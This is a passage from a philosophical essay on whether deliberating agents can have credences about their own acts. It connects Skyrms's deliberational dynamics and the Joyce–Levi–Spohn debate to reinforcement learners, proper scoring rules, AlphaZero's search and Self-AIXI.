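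The best defence is that thinking takes time. Skyrms borrowed the idea of "dynamic probability" from the statistician I. J. Good, who used it for probabilities that change through calculation instead of observation. A chess player can be 60% confident that a sacrifice works before she has calculated the line, though the answer is already fixed. The man's 0.64 could be a credence of this sort, but only until he works out where the rule leads.

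### Beliefs that make themselves true

Skyrms's model assigns probabilities to acts, but we need a reason to call them beliefs. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, offers one. In his model, an agent's confidence in the proposition "I decide to do A" rises as A comes to look better than the alternatives and falls as it comes to look worse. If A and not-A look equally good, she is equally confident of deciding on each. She normally stops deliberating when she is certain of one of them, and she makes the decision by becoming certain.

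This sounds like wishful thinking, the mistake someone makes when she grows more confident of sunshine because she wants a picnic. Joyce agrees that his agent would be making the same mistake if her beliefs about her decisions did not make themselves true. Her beliefs don't affect the weather, but under the right conditions her decision follows her belief about what she will decide, so each increase in confidence gives her evidence for that increase. Joyce takes this idea from David Velleman, who calls it epistemic freedom. The agent must also believe that if she decides on A, she will do A. Otherwise her confidence about the decision would not carry over to the act.

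In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce defends evidential autonomy, the view that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand. Suppose a diner has ordered red wine on nine of the last ten evenings. A waiter should expect her to order red again. But the diner may set the record aside while she chooses, because if she settles on white, her decision will be much better evidence about tonight than the record is. Joyce limits this freedom to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and that depend only on her decision.

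He does not let her use the resulting credence as a reason. In his view, "I will probably have the red, so I should" is always a fallacy. Act credences are part of the causal explanation of how she came to act, but they do not help justify what she did.

Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment can explain evidential autonomy. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever statement lands face up is true because it landed face up. But someone who knows the coin is biased can't ignore the bias before the toss. So even if a belief will be true once adopted, the evidence about which belief will be adopted still counts. Liu and Price attribute the autonomy to transparency instead. The diner is choosing a wine, and her drinking record doesn't bear on which wine is better tonight. They also think Joyce's wording is too weak when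 he says that she need not follow the record. On their view, she has stopped asking the question the record would help to answer.

The coin is a good objection to the argument as Joyce states it, and partial beliefs raise another difficulty. A man who is certain that he will go to Aleppo, and who stays certain, goes there. For a credence of 0.7 to make itself true in the same way, he would have to go to Aleppo seven times in ten when something interrupts his deliberation at that point. Skyrms's model assumes this. Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, describes it in terms of a "default mixed act", the lottery that an agent falls back on because decision makers always end up doing something. But people may not work that way, since a diner who is leaning 70–30 towards red when the waiter arrives might order red every time. A stochastic policy does choose acts with the probabilities it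 assigns them, so Joyce's warrant for intermediate credences suits a machine with such a policy better than it suits most people.

The status of the numbers is less clear in Joyce's later work. Joyce discusses a case by Andy Egan in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009). You have a gun aimed at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 because he will have you tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. There is a 30% chance that you have a brain lesion that makes your hands tremble, which would cause you to miss. The lesion also raises the chance that a person shoots from 10% to 70%. Your initial probability of shooting is therefore 0.28, and shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But as you become more inclined to shoot, it becomes more likely that you have the lesion. Deliberation settles when the probability of the lesion is 0.5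 and both acts are worth 0.

The probability of shooting at that point depends on how you regard your own leaning. If you treat it as data about yourself, and keep your original view of how likely the lesion is given that you shoot, you end at 0.60. If you treat it as something you are doing within whatever limits the lesion sets, and keep your original view of how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, you end at 0.40. Joyce prefers 0.40 but says he has no principled argument against 0.60. Ordinary credences can also depend on background assumptions, but the assumption here is about how free you are, and no further evidence about the lesion would settle it.

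### The same equation in a reinforcement learner

Skyrms's rule comes from evolutionary game theory, where p is the share of a population that follows some strategy and strategies with above-average success spread. If the steps become very small, the rule turns into the replicator dynamics:

dp/dt = p × [U(act) − U(status quo)]

(The Darwin dynamic also divides by the status quo, which changes the speed but not the direction.)

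A simple reinforcement learner follows the same equation. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) describes cross learning, in which the learner has a probability for each action and no model of the world. After each action, it raises that action's probability by the step size times the reward times the probability that the action did not already have, and it scales the others down to fit. Put this learner in the man's position for many trips, with Death predicting its policy each time. Let the step size be 0.01 and the probability of Aleppo 0.70. A trip to Aleppo earns 13 on average and raises the probability by 0.01 × 13 × 0.3 = 0.039. A stay in Damascus earns 17 on average and lowers it by 0.01 × 17 × 0.7 = 0.119. Since the learner goes to Aleppo 70% of the time, the average change is

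0.7 × 0.039 − 0.3 × 0.119 = −0.0084

The replicator equation gives the same figure, 0.01 × 0.7 × (13 − 14.2) = −0.0084. Any single run is noisy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin with the 1997 theorem that the learner's path approaches the replicator path as the step size goes to zero.

The link extends to larger systems. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that training a softmax policy with the natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by e raised to the action's value and then rescales, which is a standard discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics. The ordinary policy gradient matches less closely. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the replicator expression, an action's probability times its advantage over the average, but as the change in the action's score rather than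 in its probability.

So the same equation describes a man thinking about where to go, a learner that has made thousands of trips, and a caravan town in which 70% of the travellers currently choose Aleppo. For the man, p may be a credence. For the learner it is a propensity, and for the town it is the proportion of travellers who choose Aleppo, which is not a degree of confidence. The way p changes therefore can't show that it is a credence, even if the change closely resembles deliberation.

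A better test is how each agent uses the number. The man used his 0.70 as a premise in working out where Death was. If he learns that Death chose the city by tossing a fair coin, he should immediately stop treating his own leaning as evidence about Death, and both cities become worth 15 to him whatever he is inclined to do. The cross learner cannot take in this news. Although Death read its policy, the learner never used its 0.70 to work out where Death was, so its probabilities change only through rewards from further trips.

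### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of situation in general in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the situation and the action, but in the environments they studied it can also depend directly on the policy. They give the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a car almost always brakes, they cut in front of it, so careful driving does worse as a known policy than it did in occasional trials.

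Their theorem concerns value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent is following that policy. (They call this strong ratifiability, to distinguish it from a weaker condition that ignores actions the policy never takes.) If a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that in the long run the learner almost always takes an action with a nearly maximal estimate. If the learner settled on a policy that regularly took an inferior action, its estimate for that action would eventually fall below its estimate for a better one, and it would move away from the policy.

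Newcomb's problem shows how much reward an agent can lose this way. A predictor puts a large prize in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent can take the closed box alone or add an open box with a small, certain prize. In Bell and colleagues' version, a policy that takes one box with probability q earns 10q on average when it takes one box and 10q + 5 when it takes both. Taking both boxes is better by 5 whatever q is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5. Always taking one box would earn 10, but a value-based learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on that policy.

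In Death in Damascus the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which is also the best policy and the man's resting point in Skyrms's model. An epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades can't settle on it, because such a learner always strongly favours one city. Softmax learners do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which meeting Death pays 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus, and escaping him pays 10 in either city. The ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two times in three, and in simulations the learners found it reliably as long as the temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which a ratifiable policy exists but softmax learners never settle on any policy.

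The theorem shows that a learner can reach the ratifiable policy without having a credence about itself, although philosophers wrote the ratifiability condition for self-aware deliberators. They usually define it with a thought experiment in which an agent supposes that she has decided on an act and asks whether she would still prefer it. That takes some belief about her own decision, at least a hypothetical one. Bell and colleagues' learners store only the average reward in Aleppo and the average reward in Damascus, with no estimate of where Death is or of how often they travel. Their environment responds to their policy, so the rewards alone can lead them to the ratifiable policy.

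### Choosing as inferring one's own action

Some theories of control go further than Joyce and treat choosing as a kind of inference about one's own action. In planning as inference, a robot supposes that things went well and infers which way it probably turned. This design belongs to a family of reinforcement learning methods called control as inference.

The Darwin dynamic is the same calculation. We can treat a utility of 13 out of a possible 20 as a 0.65 chance of success, and 17 as 0.85. If the prior probability of Aleppo is 0.70, then the probability that the man went there, given that he succeeded, is 0.7 × 0.65 / (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.85), or 0.64. Joyce calls this rule "Bayesian dynamics". Most versions of control as inference make the chance of success proportional to e raised to the reward, which gives the update in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*.

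But the man has not learned that he will succeed. In the next round, the rule makes him suppose again that he will, starting from the 0.64 he reached by supposing it the first time. This is double counting if the rule is meant to handle evidence. A detective who counted the same fingerprint as new evidence every hour would soon be certain of a suspect's guilt. But there is nothing wrong with the rule as a way of gradually strengthening a preference.

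According to active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, brains have no separate machinery for reward. Their model of the world predicts sensations, including those of being warm, fed and safe, and they act to make these predictions come true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is correct. To plan, the brain gives each possible course of action a probability, which is higher if the course is likely to produce preferred sensations or reduce uncertainty. The theory describes this probability as a belief about what the agent is doing. Taken literally, this implies that any robot built to this design has credences about its own acts.

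Critics object that the theory confuses wanting with expecting. A prisoner may long to be free but fully expect to stay in his cell. If his desire were a prediction, he would expect to be freed. Defenders reply that their models contain two distributions, one over the outcomes the agent prefers and one over the outcomes it predicts from each action. The prisoner's freedom is probable in the first and improbable in the second.

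That reply works for outcomes but helps less with acts. An active inference program calculates the probability of each course of action by comparing those two distributions, so strengthening a preference changes the probability without any new evidence about the agent. The defender then needs Joyce's argument that such a belief is justified because the agent goes on to make it true. Still, unlike the junction robot's 0.7, this probability is typically also used to predict what the program is about to sense, by averaging over the courses of action it might be taking. A program that gives turning left a probability of 90% will therefore interpret an ambiguous sensation differently from one that gives it 10%. This makes the probability much more like a belief than the robot's 0.7 is, even though preferences helped to produce it.

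### Whether a partial intention is a belief

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi are describing the same thing in different words. Both accept that a deliberating agent can lean towards an act, and that the leaning has a strength and a content ("I go to Aleppo"). Joyce thinks intentions consist partly of beliefs, so for him a leaning of 0.7 involves a credence of 0.7. Levi, like Ramsey, reserves the word "belief" for states based on evidence. Liu and Price see little left to dispute, because Joyce doesn't claim that the leaning is based on prior evidence and Levi doesn't deny that people form intentions.

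If that is right, replacing "credence" with "partial intention" throughout Skyrms's model should make no difference, but it does in the Damascus case. The man calculates the value of each city from his credence about where Death is, which equals his credence about where he will go. If he may not have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about where Death is, a consequence Spohn accepted. Then he has no expected utilities and can't start deliberating. A partial intention to go to Aleppo does not help by itself, because an intention is not a premise about where Death is.

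Liu and Price answer this in a footnote by distinguishing the whole of a long deliberation from each step in it. After a step, the man can notice how far he now leans towards Aleppo and form a credence from that. Ramsey could allow this, since the belief comes after the intention and uses it as evidence. During the next step, the man uses that credence while he adjusts how far he leans.

This rescues the agreement between Joyce and Ramsey, but Levi's position is harder to save. After the first step, and even after the tenth, the man still hasn't decided between the two cities, yet he has a credence about which one he will go to. Levi's strong thesis rules out such a credence while he is deliberating. To avoid the counterexample, Levi would have to restrict the thesis to the moment of each adjustment, which is much less than he claimed.

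Joyce's 2009 talk also fits the diagnosis badly. He describes act probabilities during deliberation as "just predictions about future behavior", which assume, among other things, that the agent's current motives are a guide to her final ones. Once she reaches equilibrium, he says, the probabilities measure the strength of her motives and are no longer straightforward predictions. Someone who reaches equilibrium at 0.40 for shooting believes that people with her motives shoot 40% of the time, but she need not give herself a 40% chance of shooting. If a prediction rests on an assumption about motives that can be false, the prediction and the motive are separate states.

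A program that ran Skyrms's model could use one variable for the man's current leaning and another for the record of it that he uses to estimate where Death is. The model keeps the two equal by copying the first into the second after every round. If an engineer stopped the copying and left the record at 0.70, Aleppo would be worth 13 and Damascus 17 in every round, and the leaning towards Aleppo would fall from 0.70 to 0.64, then to 0.58, and so on towards zero. The man would end up almost settled on staying in Damascus while still acting on a credence of 0.70 that he would be in Aleppo.

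## Bets and scoring rules on an agent's own acts

Skyrms's model assigns the man in Damascus a credence of 0.70 in going to Aleppo. To find out what a real agent believes, decision theorists usually offer it bets. Spohn and Levi argued that this method fails when the agent bets on what it is about to do.

### The betting argument

Ramsey thought a degree of belief was a causal property, roughly the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea of measuring it by the strength of the feeling that accompanies it. His model was betting, which he applied widely because "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. Liu and Price call this a functional definition, because it identifies a credence by the choices that the credence and the agent's desires together produce. On this definition, someone with a credence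 of 0.7 in rain will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and up to $7 for one that pays $10.

The price an agent will pay for a ticket on its own act is no longer proportional to the payout. As Spohn pointed out, the agent cares only about its gain, the payout minus the price. If the gain is large enough to make the agent prefer that act, it buys the ticket and performs the act. Rabinowicz gives the example of an agent who prefers B to A but would switch for any gain above 4. A ticket on A that costs 10 and pays 15 is worth buying. One that costs 4 and pays 6 is not, although the odds are the same.

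The same thing happens with a program that always takes the option it values most. Suppose it values A at 1 and B at 0, and someone offers it a ticket that pays s if it does B. Buying the ticket and doing B is worth s minus the price. Its best alternative, refusing the ticket and doing A, is worth 1. So it buys the ticket at any price below s − 1 and then does B.

| Ticket on B pays | Highest price the program will pay | Apparent betting rate |
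|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

The figures in the last column make sense as prices, but they aren't credences. If they were, the program might be 90% confident of doing B, an act it would never perform without the ticket. It will pay up to the full payout for a ticket on A, a betting rate of 1, so the two rates can add up to 1.9. With ordinary bets, a bookmaker could exploit such rates by selling the program both tickets. That doesn't work here, because once the program holds a ticket that pays 10 on A, A is worth 11 to it, and it will pay nothing for a ticket that pays 10 on B.

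Liu and Price explain the failure within Ramsey's own framework. They compare his agent to someone setting a row of switches, one for each gamble on offer. The pattern of settings reveals the agent's credences. A gamble on one of the switches reveals nothing more, because it only attaches a prize to a setting. If an agent can accept or refuse gamble A, and can also accept or refuse a side bet that it will accept A, it has four options. Liu and Price write out the value of each option, and none of the four expressions includes the probability that the agent will accept A.

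Levi drew a stronger conclusion from the same four combinations and used it to argue against act credences that double as betting rates. If the agent prefers A, it will pay anything up to the full payout for a ticket on A. If its betting rate is also its credence, it must be certain that it will do A. By Levi's weak thesis, B is then no longer an option, so the rules of rational choice have no option left to rule out.

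Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy a ticket and do A does not mean being willing to buy the ticket on its own. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he should not accelerate. Levi replies that an agent that controls both the purchase and the act cannot have such doubts. His reply holds for the program in the table, which picks the purchase and the act together, but not for an agent that buys a ticket and then leaves the act to a random draw.

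### Tickets for an agent that randomises

A softmax agent at temperature 1 with the same values, 1 for A and 0 for B, does A with probability 0.73. If it holds a ticket that pays 1 if it does A, the value of A rises to 2 and the probability to 0.88. A bookmaker who sold the ticket for 0.73 would lose about 0.15 on average.

Without the ticket, the agent's average result is 0.73. With it, the agent gets 2 about 88% of the time, an average of 1.76. The agent should therefore pay up to 1.03 for a ticket that can never pay more than 1. The ticket is worth this much because it also makes the agent choose the better act more often. The small stakes that Spohn specified do not remove the discrepancy between betting rate and probability. A ticket that pays 0.01 is worth about 0.0093, a betting rate of 0.93 for an act with a probability of 0.73.

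There is an exception. Many reinforcement learners receive an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping their choices varied. For two acts with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and zero when the agent always does the same thing. For an agent that wants the highest total of average value and entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy, the softmax policy is the best one available. A slight change in the mix then neither helps nor hurts, so a small ticket is worth only its payout times its chance of paying. This agent's betting rate for A at small stakes is 0.73, exactly its action probability. (For the ticket that pays 1, it is 0.81.)

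So the betting argument does not show that every agent lacks a betting rate for its own acts. Spohn could reply that this agent, like the forgetful driver with her randomising device, has chosen a lottery and is betting on its outcome.

### Scoring the agent's forecasts

An engineer could ask the agent for a forecast and score it instead of selling tickets. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier penalty is a proper rule that takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.25.

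Now let a robot forecast its own turn, and let the penalty count in the training of the whole robot. If it turns left with probability p and forecasts p, its expected penalty is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If a robot accurately forecasts the probability that it will turn left, its expected Brier score is 0.25 if it turns left half the time, 0.09 if it does so 90% of the time, and zero if it always turns the same way. Lower scores are better, so the robot can improve its score by becoming more predictable, even though its forecasts are accurate in all three cases.

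Suppose the two corridors are equally good and the robot also gets an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Without the penalty, the best policy is to turn left half the time. Moving the probability of turning left away from 0.5 by a small amount d loses about 2d² of entropy and reduces the Brier penalty by d². If the penalty has weight w, the move therefore raises the total reward once w is above 2. At a weight of 2.5, the best policy is to take one corridor, either one, 86% of the time, and at a weight of 3 it is 93%. The logarithmic penalty, another proper rule, has a stronger effect. Its expected value for an accurate forecast is the entropy itself, so a weight of 1 cancels the bonus and any larger weight makes complete predictability best. A robot could therefore score very well because it knows its habits or because training has made it easy to predict.

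A second problem arises if the forecast itself influences the turn. For example, a steering program might use the forecast q to turn the robot left with probability 0.2 + 0.5q. The only accurate forecast is then 0.4, which has an average penalty of 0.24. But a forecast of 0 scores best, with an average penalty of 0.20, even though it rules out a left turn that the robot will then make 20% of the time.

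Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the expert believes after making it. They call an accurate forecast, like the 0.4 here, a fixed point. If there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They showed that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes, so this solution isn't available for a robot choosing among three exits at a crossroads. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive in a two-outcome model with audits.

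Another approach changes how the forecaster looks for a good score. If it takes the current frequency of left turns as given and only tries to match it, a forecast of 0 leads to forecasts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues show that notions of optimality of this kind do favour fixed points.

Proper scoring assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper. The 2025 paper studies forecasters who give a separate forecast for each action someone might take and are scored on the forecast for the action taken. This works for forecasting the results of actions. "A 0.9 chance of reaching the dock after a left turn" stays correct however often the robot turns left. But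 if the event is the turn itself, the forecast becomes "it turns left, if it turns left", which has probability 1. Spohn exempted such trivial probabilities from his ban, and they carry no information about what the robot will do.

### Hard to measure, or absent

Rabinowicz and Joyce both reply that the betting argument is about measurement. Joyce accuses Levi of relying on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and thinks that act credences are merely difficult to measure. Rabinowicz notes that bets can disturb ordinary credences too. If a stranger offers you a bet against some event, you may suspect that she knows something and change your credence. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would probably lie awake if a million dollars depended on it, and nobody concludes from this that he has no such credence.

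Spohn himself granted much of this. He opened his 1977 paper by agreeing with philosophers of science that a theoretical term can be meaningful even if no observation defines it, and he counted subjective probability as such a term. The failure of one method of measuring act credences is therefore weak evidence against them unless they also serve no theoretical purpose. Spohn argued separately that they serve none, and he put that argument first.

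If act credences exist, some less intrusive method might reveal them. Rabinowicz proposes a betting commitment, in which the agent agrees to a price before knowing whether it will have to buy or sell the ticket. Suppose its credence in A is 0.73 and the ticket pays 1 if A is true. At a price of 0.60, buying has an expected gain of 0.13 and selling has an expected loss of 0.13. An agent that judges the commitment by the worse of these two expected results will accept only a price of 0.73. This requires the agent to be wholly ignorant of which side it will get. If it knows that a fair coin will decide, the expected gains and losses cancel at every price, so its acceptance reveals nothing about its credence. Rabinowicz admits that such ignorance is rare and that the method is not promising in practice.

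Death in Damascus allows a more practical test. Someone sells the man a ticket that pays 1 if Death is in Aleppo. Death has already chosen, so travelling to Aleppo can't make the ticket pay, and a man who counts only what his acts cause has no new reason to go or to stay. At the start he should pay up to 0.70, which is also his credence that he will go. After one round of deliberation he should pay 0.64. (If he foresees where his deliberation is heading, he will pay 0.50 straight away. And if he treats his acts as evidence about Death as well as causes, the ticket does give him a motive to go.)

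Spohn has to deny that the man has a credence about where Death is, but the betting argument doesn't support that denial, because this ticket adds no prize to either act. Levi goes further and argues that if deliberation crowds out prediction, Newcomb's problem and cases like it are not proper decision problems. As a reply to the ticket on Death, his argument assumes that deliberation crowds out prediction, which is the thesis in dispute.

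### Reading the number directly

An engineer can read the 0.73 from a machine's memory without offering the machine any bets. This doesn't change the machine's incentives, so the difficulty Joyce and Rabinowicz raise seems to disappear.

A defender of Ramsey's definition would answer that the engineer has found a number but still has to show that it is a credence. Neither the variable's name nor its value is enough to show this. For example, a program that ran Joyce's model of the murder case would first store a prediction and later store the strength of a motive in the same variable, so a value of 0.40 could be either.

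The definition requires the number to guide choices, which is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose a robot can call a lift to the end of the left corridor before it turns. Without the lift, turning left is worth 0.4 and turning right 0.6. Calling the lift raises the value of turning left by 0.5 but lowers the value of either route by 0.2. If the robot always takes its most valued option and plans both steps together, it compares the four possible plans and chooses to call the lift and turn left, which is worth 0.7. It doesn't use a forecast of its turn. If it had relied on a forecast from a log of earlier trips without a lift, it would have predicted a right turn, not called the lift, and ended up with 0.6. Calling the lift is like buying a betting ticket on turning left, because it benefits the robot only if it turns left. The same is true of any preparation that improves one particular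 act, so the betting argument covers much more than gambling.

Huw Price has suggested that a deliberating agent may have "muted" act credences, meaning credences that play no part in guiding its decision. Hájek, who reports the suggestion, doubts that it fits a functional definition, since a credence without its function would not be a credence. The same doubt applies to a number that an engineer can read but the program never uses. Hájek himself thinks the main function of a credence is to represent uncertainty, and guiding decisions is secondary. On that broader view, a stored number could qualify as a credence by supporting inferences, as the man's credence about his journey supports one about Death.

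Liu and Price imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that predicts what he will do from his restaurant bookings and purchases. A model of the agent that uses his own credences where he has them and the assistant's where he doesn't will contain credences about his present acts. They consider this extension of Ramsey's model trivial and see the example as a reason to ask what people mean by "agent".

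### Keeping the forecast away from the act

An engineer can build something similar inside a robot. A second network forecasts the turn and writes its forecast to a file that the steering program cannot read. After the turn, the engineer scores the forecast. The engineer must use the score to train only the forecasting network, because otherwise the robot will again drift towards predictable turns. When neither the forecast nor its score can affect the steering, the network does best by reporting 0.73 for the softmax agent. It can also buy tickets on the turn at a rate of 0.73, whatever the stakes, if the steering program receives no information about them.

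Rabinowicz considered a human version, in which a person accepts a bet on his own act and immediately forgets it. He raised the objection that someone who decides on the bet and the act at the same moment has no time to forget. The robot doesn't need any, since the information never reaches the part that steers. Levi's reply would be that the network can accept or refuse the bet but cannot choose the turn, so it is a spectator, and he never denied that spectators can predict. (Whether the network is part of the agent that decides is a further question.)

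Sealing the forecast also prevents the robot from using it. Suppose the softmax robot's A is a left turn and the forecast is now unsealed. The robot calls a free lift whenever the forecast for left is above 0.5, and the lift raises the value of the left corridor by 1. A forecast of 0.73 was accurate while the file was sealed, but now it leads the robot to call the lift and turn left with probability 0.88. A forecaster that allows for this will report 0.88, which is now the only accurate forecast. This forecast responds to evidence about the robot and guides its choice to call the lift, but it is accurate only because the robot acts on it.

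## Agents that compute a prediction of their own next action

A robot that reads its own forecast before calling the lift uses a prediction of one act, the turn, to choose another, the call. Spohn's main argument for his principle concerns a single act, because he held that a credence about an act has no use in deciding whether to perform that same act. A decision maker needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result. She then performs the act she likes best, whatever its probability. Since the probability doesn't affect her choice, Spohn saw no sense in ascribing it to her.

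An agent's credence that it will perform an act cancels out of the act's expected utility. Suppose a robot reaches its dock with probability 0.9 after a left turn. If its credence in turning left is 0.7, its credence in turning left and reaching the dock is 0.63, so the probability of reaching the dock given a left turn is 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9. If its credence in turning left is only 0.1, the calculation is 0.09 / 0.1, which is again 0.9. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Joyce writes that act probabilities "wash out" of expected utility, and he concludes that they are harmless, because no one can use them to argue "I will probably do it, so I should". Spohn concludes from the same cancellation that act probabilities do not belong in the model.

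The cancellation concerns the formula that gives each act its value. Real agents also have to compute the formula, usually in limited time and with beliefs they are still learning.

### Forecasts that direct a search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, forecasts the outcome of its own deliberation. Its neural network looks at a position and outputs an estimate of who is winning and a probability P for each legal move. The program then runs many simulations. Each one follows a line of moves to a position the search has not reached before, takes the network's evaluation of that position, and adds it to the running average for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

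Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried this move, n is the number of those simulations, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move that the most simulations tried. MuZero, its 2019 successor, uses nearly the same formula but learns a model of the game instead of starting with the rules.

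Training adjusts P towards the share of simulations that each move received. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes this as consolidating the planning process into a search policy. The adjustment is the one that would make any predictor more accurate, without the reward multiplier used in REINFORCE. When P differs from the search's result, training changes P, so P has a belief's direction of fit, which the junction robot's 0.7 lacked. The belief is about what the program will do, not which move is best. If the search regularly overlooks a winning queen sacrifice, P will learn to give the sacrifice a low probability even though it is the best move.

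Suppose move A is worth 0.50, move B is worth 0.55, c is 1, and every simulation returns the true value. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. After 100 simulations, about 70 have tried A and 30 have tried B. The scores are then 0.50 + 0.8 × 10/71 = 0.613 for A and 0.55 + 0.2 × 10/31 = 0.615 for B, so the next simulation tries B. But if the search stopped here, the program would play A, the worse move.

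| Simulations | Share that try B if its P is 0.2 | Share that try B if its P is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 97% |

The program uses P only to allocate search among moves, not to estimate their values. With enough simulations, it plays B whatever the network predicted, but with only 100, the prediction determines its choice. Relying on the prediction is a sensible way to use limited time, although it resembles the reasoning that Joyce calls a fallacy. A chess player with two minutes left does well to look first at the sort of move she usually plays, because her earlier thinking shaped that habit.

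Forecasts of later moves do affect Q. Q averages over the continuations that the search simulates, and P at later positions determines which continuations those are. But the thesis normally allows such forecasts.

Spohn could fairly reply that he was modelling an ideal decision maker, who has no need to ration her attention. But that narrows his argument considerably, since every person and machine has to ration attention. Levi's phrase "useless epiphenomenon" doesn't fit a number that can change which move the program plays.

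It is less clear that AlphaZero has an act credence while it deliberates, because P stays fixed during the search. After 10,000 simulations, 85% of which tried B, an observer would expect the program to play B, but P still gives B a probability of 0.2. The program is still using a forecast it made before deliberating, like the out-of-date 75% that Liu and Price would let Marple keep on record. AlphaZero is therefore a better counterexample to the argument from uselessness than to the thesis itself.

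### Self-AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a standard for general intelligence. It assigns a nonzero probability to every computable environment, higher for simpler ones, and updates these probabilities from what it observes. It plans by considering every possible sequence of future acts and observations, which no computer could do.

Catt and colleagues' agent, Self-AIXI, replaces most of the planning with self-prediction. Besides its beliefs about environments, it has a weighted mixture of policies, each a hypothesis about how it behaves. It updates the weights according to how accurately each policy predicts its acts, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes. For each available act, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward of performing that act now and then behaving as the mixture predicts. It takes the act with the highest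 expected reward.

Suppose a robot of this kind gives equal weight to two hypotheses about itself. Under the first, it turns left at any junction with probability 0.9, and under the second, with probability 0.3. It therefore forecasts that it will turn left now with probability 0.6. A right turn leads to the dock with probability 0.68. A left turn leads to a second junction, where another left turn leads to the dock with probability 0.9 and a right turn with probability 0.2.

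Turning left now is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its weight to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The probability of another left turn is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the chance of reaching the dock is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. This is higher than 0.68, so the robot turns left. If it did not count the present turn as evidence, it would put the probability of a second left turn at 0.6 and the chance of reaching the dock after turning left now at 0.62, so it would go right.

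Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that an equation in the original paper omits this update on the latest act, probably by mistake. In their corrected definition, the forecasts of later acts take the present act into account, but the agent's forecast of the present act is not part of the value. The robot compares 0.725 with 0.68, and its initial 0.6 does not affect the comparison.

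So Self-AIXI obeys Spohn's rule when it chooses, although it has the sort of number he wanted to exclude. After turning left, the robot uses that number to update its hypotheses about itself. It divides by 0.6, and the update is larger if the turn was unexpected. The update affects its later forecasts, which it does use in choosing.

Self-prediction can also mislead. Neither of the robot's hypotheses describes an agent that picks the best option, but at the second junction the robot would compare 0.9 with 0.2 and certainly turn left. The true value of going there is therefore 0.9, not 0.62 or 0.725. A robot that leaves out the update goes right and then counts the right turn as evidence about itself. Its forecast of a left turn drops to 0.375, which lowers its estimate for the second junction to 0.46, and it may never go there and learn how well it would have done.

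Catt and colleagues announced a proof that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. Part of the idea is that the mixture comes to recognise a pattern in its own history, namely that the agent keeps choosing what looks best, and predicts that it will go on doing so. But the proof assumes that the true policy is among the agent's hypotheses and that its self-predictions are reasonable even in situations it never enters. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions unjustified and suggest a remedy. If Self-AIXI takes a random act with some small probability, it can't avoid any junction for ever, and they prove that in the long run it comes within a small margin of the best possible performance. The margin depends on how often it acts at random. (They still need the true policy to be among the hypotheses.)

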